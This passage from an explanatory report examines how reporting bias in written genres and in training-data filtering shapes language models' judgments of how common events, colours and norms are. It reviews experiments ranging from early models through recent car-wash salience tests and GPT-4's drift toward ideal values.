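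*Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (Nuthalapati, 2026) is an overview of this choice for practitioners, with three main case studies. Netflix spent seven years breaking up its monolith after a damaged database stopped it from shipping DVDs for about three days in 2008. It now runs more than a thousand services. Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, went from about 15 services in January 2016 to more than 1,300. A team at Amazon's Prime Video instead merged the parts of a tool that monitors live video into a single process and cut infrastructure costs by more than 90%.

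Much of this material comes from the companies themselves, including the Netflix and Prime Video technology blogs and an Atlassian conference talk. Two of the stories are ambitious successes and the third is a dramatic reversal. The one serious failure, that of Netflix's database, opens one of the success stories. None of the three is about a team that built a single program, kept it, and had nothing to announce. One author's choice of cases can't show how common each kind of story is, but it illustrates how a set of famous examples can include successes for both sides of a debate and still omit what may be the most common outcome.

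Measuring the skew would require comparing the share of posts and talks about microservices with the share of systems that use them, but there seems to be no such count. Nuthalapati cites a 2024 survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in which 80% of respondents used Kubernetes, a tool for running software across many machines, in production, up from 66% a year earlier. Kubernetes can also run a monolith, so these figures don't measure microservice use. The foundation is also the home of Kubernetes, and its survey respondents are probably keener on such tools than most.

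Nuthalapati also cites a review of organisations that moved back to monoliths because of cost, complexity and other problems. The review could only include reversals that someone had written about, so it can't show how often they happen.

### Founders' accounts

Nobody seems to have compared founders' books and blog posts with a register of all new businesses. The closest evidence concerns what academics and the business press write about founders. *Scholars Should Study Everyday Entrepreneurs, Not Gazelles* (Aldrich and Ruef, 2020) reports that only 0.3% of US business owners in representative samples have firms with venture capital. From 2001 to 2016, just over 100 US companies a year went public. Aldrich and Ruef's 2018 article, *Unicorns, Gazelles, and Other Distractions on the Way to Understanding Real Entrepreneurship*, puts ordinary business starts in the hundreds of thousands, even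 counting only firms with employees.

Aldrich and Ruef analysed the leading entrepreneurship journals and found a consistent bias toward heavily funded companies, with signs that it had grown over the previous decade. They trace it partly to an understandable interest in jobs and new technology, and partly to new databases of venture capital deals, which made funded companies easier to study. Researchers who wait until a company is prominent enough to enter a standard database miss the earlier period, when many attempts to start a company fail.

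These figures are good evidence that scholars neglect ordinary firms, but weaker evidence about what founders write. Founders' accounts probably have a similar skew, since publishers and readers are more interested in a company that grew quickly than in one that has supported a family for twenty years. But founders also write about spectacular failures, and without a count nobody can tell how many accounts there are of each kind.

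### Question-and-answer forums

People use forums when they are stuck, so forum posts should overrepresent difficulty. Researchers can test this for programming by comparing how often people ask about a tool with how often programs use it.

In *Using and Asking*, Kavaler, Posnett and colleagues studied Android, Google's operating system for phones, which provides app developers with *classes*, or named bundles of ready-made code. They counted how often 109,273 free apps called on each class and how many questions mentioned it on Stack Overflow, a popular forum for programmers. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the points followed a line with a slope of about 0.31. A class that is used ten times as much as another therefore attracts only about twice as many questions (10^0.31 ≈ 2.0), or about a fifth as many per use.

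The relationship was about as strong after they allowed for the size of each class and the length of its documentation. They suggest that once someone has answered a question, later programmers find the answer by searching instead of asking again. If so, the number of questions depends more on how many different problems a tool causes than on how many people use it. Linares-Vasquez, Bavota and colleagues (2014), in *How do API changes trigger stack overflow discussions?*, also found that Android developers usually have more questions when the behaviour of existing code changes.

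The skew here is milder than in court decisions or case reports. Popular classes still get the most questions, so the forum preserves the order of popularity reasonably well but understates the differences. Stack Overflow also covered 87% of Android's classes, as Parnin, Treude and colleagues found in *Crowd documentation*. More than 35,000 developers had contributed, and people had viewed the material over 70 million times, which gives an idea of how often people use it without writing anything.

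Kavaler and colleagues also left out code pasted into questions, because popular classes appear in it whether or not they are the problem. In a corpus that includes this code, how often a class appears would probably follow its actual use more closely than the slope of 0.31 suggests.

### Manuals, textbooks and code

Some professional writing does cover routine work, such as manuals, textbooks, standards and checklists, because somebody needs the ordinary procedure in writing. As with the photograph captions, writers describe ordinary things when the task calls for it. Kavaler and colleagues took their list of Android classes from the official documentation, and many of those classes had no forum questions. A corpus with many manuals will therefore contain a lot of information about how people are supposed to do routine work.

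Information about designs that simply work may be easy to find but thinly spread. In *Where does Google find API documentation?*, Treude and Aniche (2018) searched for the parts of ten popular programming tools and found their documentation dispersed among many sources. Most of these sources covered new functions quickly, so novelty gets prompt attention even in documentation.

Manuals are much less useful for judging how common something is. A procedure that thousands of people follow every day may take up one page, and so may one that nobody has used for years. Manuals also describe what people should do, which may differ from what they do. Someone who read only the rules on reporting patient harm would expect hospitals to have reported all 15 events the rules covered, but hospitals reported only 5.

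Computer code comes closer to a record of practice because the program is the work itself, not a description of it. A developer who stores customer records in a plain database leaves that choice in the code, even if nobody would think to blog about it. Kavaler and colleagues could examine apps whose source code had never been released by extracting the calls from the finished programs. Language models learn from large amounts of public code, so their choices when writing software may reflect that code more than engineers' blogs.

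Code is also an incomplete record of practice. The apps in that study were all free, and about 82% came from English-language markets and the rest from Chinese ones. Many organisations keep their internal systems private, and no count seems to compare the designs in private code with those in public repositories. Public repositories also contain student exercises, abandoned experiments and copies of other projects. A simple count of repositories gives each of these the same weight as a program that a business has relied on for years. Code alone also rarely shows whether a design worked well in use.

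### How the genres compare

In the genres that researchers have measured well, new and difficult cases take up a larger share of the written record than of the work itself. But the best measurements are of lawsuits and patients. For engineering designs, the claim that ambitious projects crowd out routine ones in the written record rests mainly on who writes and why, with some support from the forum data.

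A corpus mixes these genres, usually in proportions that outsiders do not know. Some of the skews may partly cancel, since case reports contain too many successes and incident reports contain only failures. But both omit ordinary cases that went as expected, so combining them would still leave those cases out.

| Genre | Gains ground in the text | Loses ground or is missing | Strength of evidence |
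|---|---|---|---|
| Research journals | Results that show an effect | Null results | Strong, from complete lists of studies |
| Court decisions | Complex, uncertain and costly disputes; probably newer law | Settled cases; terms that cause no dispute | Strong but narrow: one US district, one area of law |
| Medical case reports | Rare conditions; patients who survive | Ordinary patients; failed treatments | Strong for one emergency treatment, suggestive elsewhere |
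| Hospital incident reports | Failures, by design | Uneventful care; about half of harm events | Strong for US hospitals |
| Software post-mortems | Failures | Normal operation; outages that companies keep private | No count; direction clear from the purpose |
| Engineering blogs and talks | Large, new or surprising projects | Ordinary systems that work | No count; examples only |
| Founders' accounts | Probably fast-growing, well-funded companies | Small firms; early failures | No direct count; indirect evidence from academic journals |
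| Question-and-answer forums | Problems and recent changes | Heavily used features, relative to their use | Good for Android, little elsewhere |
| Manuals, textbooks and standards | Recommended routine | How often people follow it | No count; direction clear from the purpose |
| Public code | Designs that people can share | Private systems; how well a design worked | Direct record of practice, but no comparison with private code |

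## How a model turns text frequency into a judgment of frequency

Developers copy what text they can from the web, discard most of it and train a model on the rest, which adds a second round of selection to the one writers have already made. In the selection formula, each of these steps multiplies the reporting rate by the share of the relevant text that survives. If developers discard accounts of routine work more often than accounts of failures, the corpus is more skewed than the web.

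### What developers remove before training

Language models now depend overwhelmingly on text from the web, as Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note in *Organize the Web*. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive built by a program that follows links from page to page. The program can copy only what people have put online for anyone to read, so it misses a firm's internal procedures, a hospital's records and the email in which two engineers agree to keep the old database. Routine work probably takes up a larger share of these private documents than of public ones, but the two are hard to compare.

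Developers then remove copies. A common method, MinHash, groups documents with similar wording, and developers usually keep one from each group. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that near-copies made up 3% of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and nearly 14% of RealNews, a collection of news articles. One group in C4 contained 250,933 documents.

Removing copies can reduce the skew or add to it. If a news story about a plane crash appears on hundreds of sites, counting it once brings the corpus closer to the number of crashes. But MinHash is also very good at finding pages that share a template, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out, and some of these record routine events. The 2021 paper reports that most of the copies in a Wikipedia corpus were automatically generated pages, such as sports results. Removing pages like these can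 add to the skew, because pages that cover every match, whoever won, are about as close to a complete record as the web offers. Many other copies contain no information about practice. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), the most common duplicates in OSCAR, another web corpus, were all standard text that websites repeat from page to page.

Some developers restore some of the repetition after removing duplicates. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) warns that removing too many copies can make a model worse, probably because the number of times a document appears on the web carries information. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes recording the size of each group of duplicates and using it to decide how often to repeat the document that is kept. For *K2-V2* (2025), the developers instead set the proportions of the corpus directly. How often a story appears in the finished corpus therefore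 depends partly on the developer's settings.

Quality filters can cut far more. Some use simple rules, such as those *GneissWeb* (2025) lists for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). These rules drop a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. Such rules favour continuous prose over price lists and specifications.

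*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose text these filters remove. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creator, took one other page at random from each, and applied ten common filters. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion, 42% from sites about furniture and jewellery, and 40% from online stores, but only 19% from legal sites and 20% from insurance sites.

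Other filters use a classifier, a small program that scores how closely a page resembles text the developers consider good. Lucy and colleagues found that some classifiers work like topic filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they can also favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, which leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of text with and without this filter. The filter raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, from 30.3% to 34.3%. It lowered scores on three tests of common sense: HellaSwag, about everyday situations, from 57.5% to 56.0%; PIQA, about physical tasks, from 71.3% to 69.9%; and SIQA, about social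 life, from 49.9% to 47.9%. Scores on two other commonsense tests rose slightly. *SmolLM2* (2025) found a similar trade-off, with models doing better on exam-style tests after training on FineWeb-Edu and better on HellaSwag after training on a more conversational corpus.

Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mix of topics that would help most with HellaSwag. This mix contained more text about home and hobbies, more about fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. The Gopher rules cut fashion more heavily than any other topic, so some filters seem to discard text useful for everyday knowledge.

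This is only indirect evidence about ordinary practice, because a fashion page may announce a novelty and a legal page may explain a standard procedure. An educational filter probably also keeps many textbooks that describe routine work. Nobody seems to have checked whether filters discard accounts of routine success more often than accounts of failure in the same field. Developers still have good reason to filter, since *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filters improved performance on nearly all tasks, even though they reduced the amount and variety of text.

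### What next-word training rewards

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Let q(w) be the share of cases in the corpus in which w follows a certain context, and m(w) the probability that the model gives it. The average penalty in that context is

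−Σ q(w) log m(w)

where the sum runs over all tokens. This is smallest when m(w) equals q(w) for every token, so the best the model can do is reproduce the proportions in the text.

On the web, "was late" makes up 94% of the combined uses of "was late" and "was on time". Suppose that people are actually late 20% of the time, and that a model predicts only these two endings. If it gives "late" a probability of 94%, its average penalty is 0.23 (using natural logarithms). If it gives "late" the true 20%, its penalty is 1.52. Training will therefore push the model away from the true figure and towards the one in the text.

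A model can reproduce the skew of stories in one context and a sound statistic in another, so it will not necessarily answer "94%" when a user asks how often people are late. A question about frequency is a very different context from a story. After the words "the share of trains that arrive late is", the corpus mostly contains figures from people who counted trains.

For the same reason, the probability of a sentence is not an estimate of how common the event is. A model that predicts one token at a time gives a sentence the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

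P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Each extra token usually lowers a sentence's probability, and so does a rare word. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" describe nearly the same event, but their probabilities can differ a lot. *Event knowledge in large language models* used such pairs to show that sentence scores depend on wording as well as plausibility. Scores were fairly stable when a sentence changed from active to passive, but less so when its words were replaced with synonyms.

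Post-training changes a model's answers further, but many of the model's preferences exist before it begins. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examined Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released every stage of its training, and found that most of the answer preferences that survive rewording were already there after pretraining.

### Three routes from text to the world

A model could get a frequency right even if the stories in its corpus are badly skewed, most simply if the corpus also states the figure. A single government table of miles travelled per crash contains better information about the risk of flying than thousands of articles about plane crashes. A general remark such as "most bananas are yellow" also gives the frequency, though less precisely. But for much ordinary practice, nobody has counted how common it is or thought it worth stating.

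A model can also generalise from related cases. Few people write that a particular person has a spleen, but a text that treats the spleen like the liver and the kidneys implies that nearly everyone has one. In 2019, Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber tested whether the internal representations of language models could be used to compare the size and weight of objects, such as a house and a person. The comparisons also worked for objects missing from the test's training examples. They found that the models ordered all the objects consistently, which would let them compare two things that no writer had compared.

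Finally, writers reveal what they take for granted. If someone reports that Sally crashed her car into a tree "but wasn't hurt", "but" implies that people usually get hurt in such crashes. Gordon and Van Durme suggested looking for sentences like this, and Shwartz and Choi tried it with five early language models on a task that involved choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. Shwartz and Choi first scored each option in sentences where it happened as expected, then added sentences where it surprisingly failed to happen. Accuracy fell for four of the models and rose by one point for the other. The best model dropped from 61% to 60%, while always picking the more common answer would have scored 55%.

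The early models handled negation badly. They rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water, because onions and watering eyes often appear together in text. A model that handles "not" and "but" better could learn more from the same text, so this is a limit of those models rather than of learning from text.

### Early models: actions and colours

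Shwartz and Choi's main experiment compared three models' scores for 20 actions and events with the real frequencies. They gave BERT and RoBERTa short templates such as "The person is …" and recorded how highly each model scored verbs like "breathing" or "murdered" in the gap. GPT-2 continued the sentence instead. The table shows how high being murdered ranked relative to breathing in each source. It also gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between all 20 scores and the real frequencies, a standard measure of mismatch on which zero is a perfect match.

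| Source | Score for being murdered, divided by score for breathing | Overall mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Google n-grams | 8.5 | 2.94 |
| BERT | 2.5 | 3.77 |
| RoBERTa | 9.7 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 | 4.6 | 3.77 |

In reality, people take about 150 billion breaths for every murder. BERT and GPT-2 came slightly closer to this ratio than the n-grams, but both models and RoBERTa were worse than the n-grams overall. Breathing makes up 24% of the real total for the 20 actions, compared with 0.35% in the n-grams and 2.0% in BERT. But the share for being murdered also rose, from 3.0% in the n-grams to 5.2% in BERT and 7.9% in RoBERTa. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models had learned some common facts that people rarely state, but amplified the bias towards rare and newsworthy events.

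The models also produced strange stories. When the prompt described a man turning on a tap, one version of GPT-2 wrote in one case that water flowed into the bathtub and in another that his blood sprayed everywhere. When a man got a parking ticket, it wrote that the police arrested him. These completions show what the models would write next, not how they would answer if asked how often people get arrested over parking.

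Colours allow a cleaner test, because people can say what colour things usually are. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They rejected anyone who did not rate spinach as mostly green, then compared the ratings with word counts from Google's collection of books.

"Green banana" was 332% more frequent there than "yellow banana". More generally, a colour preceded 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, but 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. Writers name a colour when the reader could not have guessed it. The colour mentioned most often was the typical one for only 44% of the single-colour objects.

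Language models did no better on the same objects. RoBERTa chose the right colour 43% of the time and GPT-2 40%, even though Paik and colleagues gave each model several phrasings of the question and kept its best result for each object. The models' choices also matched the text more closely than they matched people's ratings, as one would expect if the models had learned the skew. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shape, material and size, and found that larger models did not do better. In its Wikipedia data, the most common colour for a penguin was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

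### Larger models and the colour test

These models were small. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the others had fewer. Liu and colleagues tested the same 521 objects on models with up to 540 billion parameters. They asked what colour "most" objects of each kind are, and in some runs they first showed the model five examples with answers. The results for single-colour objects were very different.

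| Source | Parameters | Right colour |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from Google Books | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest version | about 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | about 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 80.8% |

These figures also understate the largest models' performance. Liu and colleagues looked at ten errors by the largest PaLM model and found only one clear mistake, a claim that picnic baskets are red. The other nine seemed to come from ambiguous questions or from how the dataset was made.

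Across all objects, the smaller versions of GPT-3 matched the word counts more closely than they matched people's ratings. Larger versions matched both better, but the largest matched people's ratings more closely than the counts. A model that had simply memorised which words appear next to each other would not do this.

The largest PaLM chose the right colour for 53.0% of single-colour objects without examples and 80.8% after five. Five answers about other objects can hardly have taught it the colours of carrots and spinach, so the examples must have helped it use information it already had. How a question is asked can therefore affect a model's answers almost as much as what the model learned.

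Liu and colleagues could not say how the larger models had reached their answers. The models may have learned from longer passages that a count of neighbouring words does not capture, or learned that writers use "most" with typical colours and not with unusual ones. The counts also came from Google Books, not from the models' training text. The experiment shows that a skewed word count need not produce a skewed answer for a simple property that someone has probably stated in writing.

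### Impossible events and unlikely ones

*Event knowledge in large language models* tested something closer to frequency. It used pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom, and checked whether each model gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability. In some pairs the less plausible version was impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher, and in others it was only unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny.

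Five models, from BERT in 2018 to the 30-billion-parameter MPT in 2023, preferred a possible event to an impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs. When the choice was between a likely and an unlikely event, they preferred the likely one in only 74% to 84% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. People scored 100% on the first task and 95% on the second. Larger models narrowed the gap, but even MPT was 11 points behind people on the second task.

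This would be expected if text over-represents unlikely events but hardly ever mentions impossible ones, though other explanations are possible. Most of the impossible sentences had an object doing something that only a person can do, which is an easy pattern to learn, although the paper found that this pattern and the choice of words did not account for the whole gap. The test also used sentence probabilities from models without post-training, and compared them with people's plausibility ratings, not with counts of how often the events happen.

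### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues found that scale helped much less in models that combine text with images. They studied the same four omissions as in their experiment with photographs, and people have a different reason for each. People leave out position because "a cat left of a dog" gives the cat an importance it may not deserve, and because the viewer's left may be the dog's right. They leave out number because writing "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six. Nobody points out that a photo contains no parrots, and people don't mention what happens after a boy throws a ball because it is obvious.

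The table gives their hand-checked estimates for COCO and for the training data of three model families: OpenCLIP (trained on LAION), LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo.

| Training data | Spatial relations | Counts | Absences | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (captions from the web) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (paid annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (partly written by GPT-4) | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
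| Molmo (paid annotators and academic datasets) | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

By comparison, the single word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The instructions to annotators clearly affected what they wrote. COCO's annotators were told not to describe what might have happened before or after, and almost none did. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo called for counts and positions. But GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's data, and many of the extra details it included were wrong, such as "left of" where "right of" was correct. Using a model to write training data does not remove the bias, since the model itself learned from people's writing.

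Models trained on this data had trouble with the same four skills. OpenCLIP, which was trained only on LAION, had to pick the right caption from several. It scored 26% to 31% on spatial relations (guessing would score 25%) and 52% to 59% on before and after (guessing would score 50%). On absences it scored about 12%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to ignore the word "not". It did better on counting, at 43% to 64%. People scored 100% on all four skills.

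Scale barely helped OpenCLIP except with counting, and its error rate on absences stayed near 87% across 32 versions. But the larger LLaVA-1.5 model scored 62% on spatial relations and the smaller one 38%, and the share of spatial captions in LLaVA-1.5's data is about 47 times that in LAION. This suggests that a larger model learns more from the examples it has, but that size helps little when there are almost none. One pair of models is weak evidence, though, and LLaVA-1.5 did not improve much with size on the other skills.

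Changing the instructions for writing captions helped more. For the same 100 photographs, 8% of captions written under COCO's instructions mentioned a spatial relation and 23% mentioned a count, compared with 21% and 43% under the instructions for PixMo, part of Molmo's data. To test whether such a change would improve a model, Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further, separately on two sets of about 26,000 examples each. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 50.7% with the set in which 6.9% of examples involved counting, and to 54.4% with the set in which 39% did.

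That is a difference of about 19 questions out of 507, so the gain is evidence of an effect, but not a large one. Kamath and colleagues used existing counting data for this test because they did not have the resources to build a full training corpus of captions written to their own instructions.

### Why scale helped with colour and not with captions

Kamath and colleagues argue that colours are easier to learn because they look similar on different objects. Black shoes are about the same colour as a black horse, so a model that sees both images and captions can learn "black" from either. "Before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so learning to recognise one does little to help a model recognise the other.

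This explains why image models get colours right, but GPT-3 and PaLM had no images in these tests. For them, the difference probably comes from the range of text they were trained on. It includes books, encyclopaedias and discussions, where some writers have a reason to say that ripe bananas are yellow. OpenCLIP was trained on captions, whose writers all have roughly the same reason to write and so leave out the same things. Adding more text of many kinds brings in writers with other purposes, and a larger model may be able to connect what they say.

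The colour test was also easier in that a model only had to rank yellow above ten other colours to be right about bananas. It could still be badly wrong about what share of bananas are green. Judging how many firms use a certain contract term, or how many projects fail, requires estimating the share itself.

Ordinary practice seems to fall between these cases. The standard way to store customer records is like the colour of a banana, because manuals and textbooks state it. How many firms follow the manual is more like the missing parrot, since hardly anyone has a reason to write it down. If so, larger models should know a lot about what people can and should do in a field, but be less reliable about how often they do it. This is an inference from experiments on objects and photographs, which did not test it directly.

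### Tests on newer models

The models in the colour and event tests are several years old, and nobody seems to have repeated Shwartz and Choi's comparison of action frequencies on models from 2025 or 2026. But one question that depends on a fact people rarely state has attracted a lot of attention. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

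Jo reported in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (February 2026) that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking. Jo then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model was wrong every time. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30%. Making the model state the situation and the goal before answering raised it to 85%, even without those details. The trials used only one question and one model, but the difference is large.

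*The Model Says Walk* (2026) changed parts of the question separately to find the cause. Six of seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. As the distance grew, the preference for walking fell in much the same way for the car wash as for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. The car wash shifted the models somewhat towards driving at every distance, so they treated the car as one consideration among several, when it should have decided the answer.

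A larger test followed in July, in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls this error *salience bias*, meaning that a prominent detail, such as a number, draws attention away from an unstated requirement. Each of its 1,145 questions contains a hidden obstacle, such as a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the models did so in fewer than 30%. Adding more numbers to a question made the error more likely.

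Wu and colleagues chose questions that had already made a model fail, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. The models usually had the knowledge they needed. In cases where four of the models had identified the obstacle but accepted the plan anyway, the researchers asked about the obstacle again without the original task, and more than 90% of the answers were correct. Simple instructions to check first whether a plan was feasible also helped a great deal.

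Reporting bias may still play a part. People often write about whether a distance is short enough to walk, but have little reason to write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. A model trained on such text would have a strong tendency to answer the question about distance and a weak one to point out that the car has to be there. But none of the three studies compared the answers with a corpus, so this is a guess. The studies do show that a model can have a piece of ordinary knowledge and still not use it when a question draws attention to something else. Tests that only ask a model for facts will miss this kind of error.

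*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to testing base rates by comparing real statistics with the characteristics that four models gave to people. All four over-represented sexual minorities, and heterosexual people were too rare in most age groups. Writers seldom mention that someone is heterosexual, just as they seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so reporting bias could explain the result. Post-training could explain it equally well, since developers may have encouraged their models to describe a more varied set of people. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to run the same test on each model before and after post-training, and count how often its corpus mentions each group.

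## Judging what is normal

Suppose that 70% of people in a line of work eat lunch at their desks, 30% approve of it, and nearly every article on the subject warns against it. If a user in that line of work asks whether the habit is normal, a model that judges by what people do would answer yes. One that judges by what people approve of would answer no, and one that judges by what people write about might describe the habit as a health problem.

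A *descriptive* norm is what most people do, and a *prescriptive* norm is what they think people should do. The word "normal" can refer to either, and neither has to match what people write about.

### When people write norms down

Grice's maxim of quantity implies that people have little reason to state a rule everyone already follows. They state it when somebody breaks it, when they teach it to a child or a new colleague, or when they disagree about it. A complaint about a passenger who took a phone call in the quiet carriage conveys both the rule and a breach of it. Thousands of such complaints show that the rule exists and that people care about it. Like incident reports, though, they don't show how often people break it, so they can make breaches look common. Staff handbooks, like other manuals, can have the opposite effect and make it seem that everyone complies.

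For the same reason, writers often leave out that someone belongs to a majority group. Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models*, give the example of people calling a man a "CEO" but a woman a "female CEO". They suspected that this habit distorts a common test for bias, in which researchers change the group named in a sentence and check whether the model's answer changes.

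Researchers trained models from three older families (RoBERTa, OPT and Llama 2) to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Some test sentences were neutral job descriptions, such as a cartoonist's, with an ethnic group added. In one collection, most models mislabelled neutral or positive sentences as negative more often when the group was white than they did on average across all groups. Many models did the same in two other collections, though in some cases the results for African Americans were similar.

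Kohankhaki and colleagues hypothesize that much English text comes from places where most people are white and writers rarely say so, which makes an explicit phrase like "white cartoonist" unusual in the models' training text. They do not think the models had a real bias against white people. They did not test their hypothesis by counting phrases in a corpus. Alternatively, writers who mention that someone is white may often be writing about racial conflict, and the models may have learned a negative association from that. This would also result from selective writing, but the cause would be the contexts in which the word appears rather than its rarity.

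Assistant-style post-training can't explain the results for RoBERTa and OPT, which never had any, but the extra training on labelled sentences might have contributed. Repeating the test in a language spoken mostly by another group would help show how much the results depend on which countries the text comes from.

### Familiar quantities and the number three

If models learn partly from instructions and advice, their idea of a typical case might drift from the average towards the ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) looked for this drift in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. They drew on research on people, including a 2017 paper in which Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe argued that the human idea of "normal" combines the average and the ideal. A model could therefore learn this combination from how people use the word, even if its corpus had no reporting bias.

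Researchers asked GPT-4 separately for the average, the ideal and a single figure for each of a set of familiar quantities. For example, GPT-4 put the average time a person spends watching television at 3.4 hours a day and the ideal at 1.9. Its single figure was 3.3, which counts as on the ideal side of the average. In an early version of the study, the single figure was on the ideal side for 24 of 36 quantities. The final version covers 500 quantities in ten areas of life. GPT-4 gave usable answers with different averages and ideals for 444 of them, and the single figure was on the ideal side for 304 (68%), compared with about half expected by chance.

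The results for the original 36 quantities, still in the paper's appendix, are a reason for doubt because 25 of the 36 single figures lie between 2 and 4, whatever the unit.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Single figure | On the ideal side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories a person consumes in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 | Yes |
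| Minutes on social media in a day | 144.1 | 30 | 3.05 | Yes |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | No |
| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.8 | No |

A diet of 3.7 calories a day counts as evidence of drift only because the ideal is lower than the average, not because it is a compromise between the two. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the 36 quantities, so any answer below the average was on the ideal side for these. A program that always answered "3" would have scored 26 out of 36, two more than GPT-4. When Sivaprasad and colleagues turned off the randomness in GPT-4's answers, all 40 single figures in that test were between 2 and 4.

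Post-training may explain these answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes models' inability to sample from distributions they can describe to the post-training that teaches them to follow instructions. If GPT-4 has the same weakness, it may give one number too often when someone asks for a single example.

The wording of the question may also have pushed the answers towards the ideal. The appendix gives the request for a single figure as "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day". This is the question about the ideal without the word "ideal". The question about the average instead refers to the hours a person "watches". A model could reasonably take "to watch" as a request for advice.

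Even perfectly random sampling could appear to drift from the average toward the ideal. Suppose nine people each tell two lies a week and a tenth person tells 30. The average is 4.8. If the ideal is zero, a person picked at random will be on the ideal side of the average 90% of the time.

The test on 500 quantities had the same basic design, so its 68% is weak evidence that ideals influence what a model considers typical. The same paper's medical example has a similar problem. GPT-4, in the role of a doctor, estimated recovery times from 35 lists of symptoms, and 26 of the estimates were on the ideal side of its own average. But in four of those 26 cases, the average was about 12.5 weeks and both the ideal and the estimate were about 12, so the difference could come from rounding.

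Sivaprasad and colleagues tested five Llama models before and after post-training, which is a more informative comparison because the questions were the same. The share of answers on the ideal side ranged from 54% to 73% after pretraining alone, and post-training raised it by 3 to 11 percentage points in each model. So post-training seems to strengthen the pattern, whatever causes it, but does not create all of it.

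### An invented hobby

The paper's other main experiment avoids most of these problems. Sivaprasad and colleagues made up a hobby called "glubbing" and showed GPT-4 how many hours each of 100 people spent on it. The figures came from a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 15, and each came with a grade from A+ to D−.

In one version of the prompt, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible, and longer hours got better grades. In another, doctors warned against long hours, and shorter hours got better grades. In the control version, hours near the average got the best grades. The researchers ran each version 100 times, asking GPT-4 to report the average and, separately, to pick a sample number.

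| Hours with the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Average of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Short | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 got the average right in every version, so it had not misread the figures. Its picks still moved towards whichever end had the better grades, by 1.8 hours in one direction and 8.5 in the other. They did not move significantly when the grades were random or missing.

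This is a better test than the familiar quantities because the prompt gives the true distribution, so researchers don't have to rely on the model's own estimate of it. The distribution is symmetrical, so an unbiased sample is as likely to be above the average as below it. Because the ideal was high in one version and low in the other, a tendency to pick a particular number could not produce both shifts.

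Sivaprasad and colleagues tried ten other ways of asking for a number, some of which asked for a number that followed the distribution. GPT-4's picks moved towards the better grades every time, but the size of the shift depended on the wording. When short hours were best, the picks averaged between 39.1 and 43.6, so the original figure of 36.5 overstates the usual effect. When long hours were best, GPT-4 still averaged 47.0 after a direct warning not to pick too high a number.

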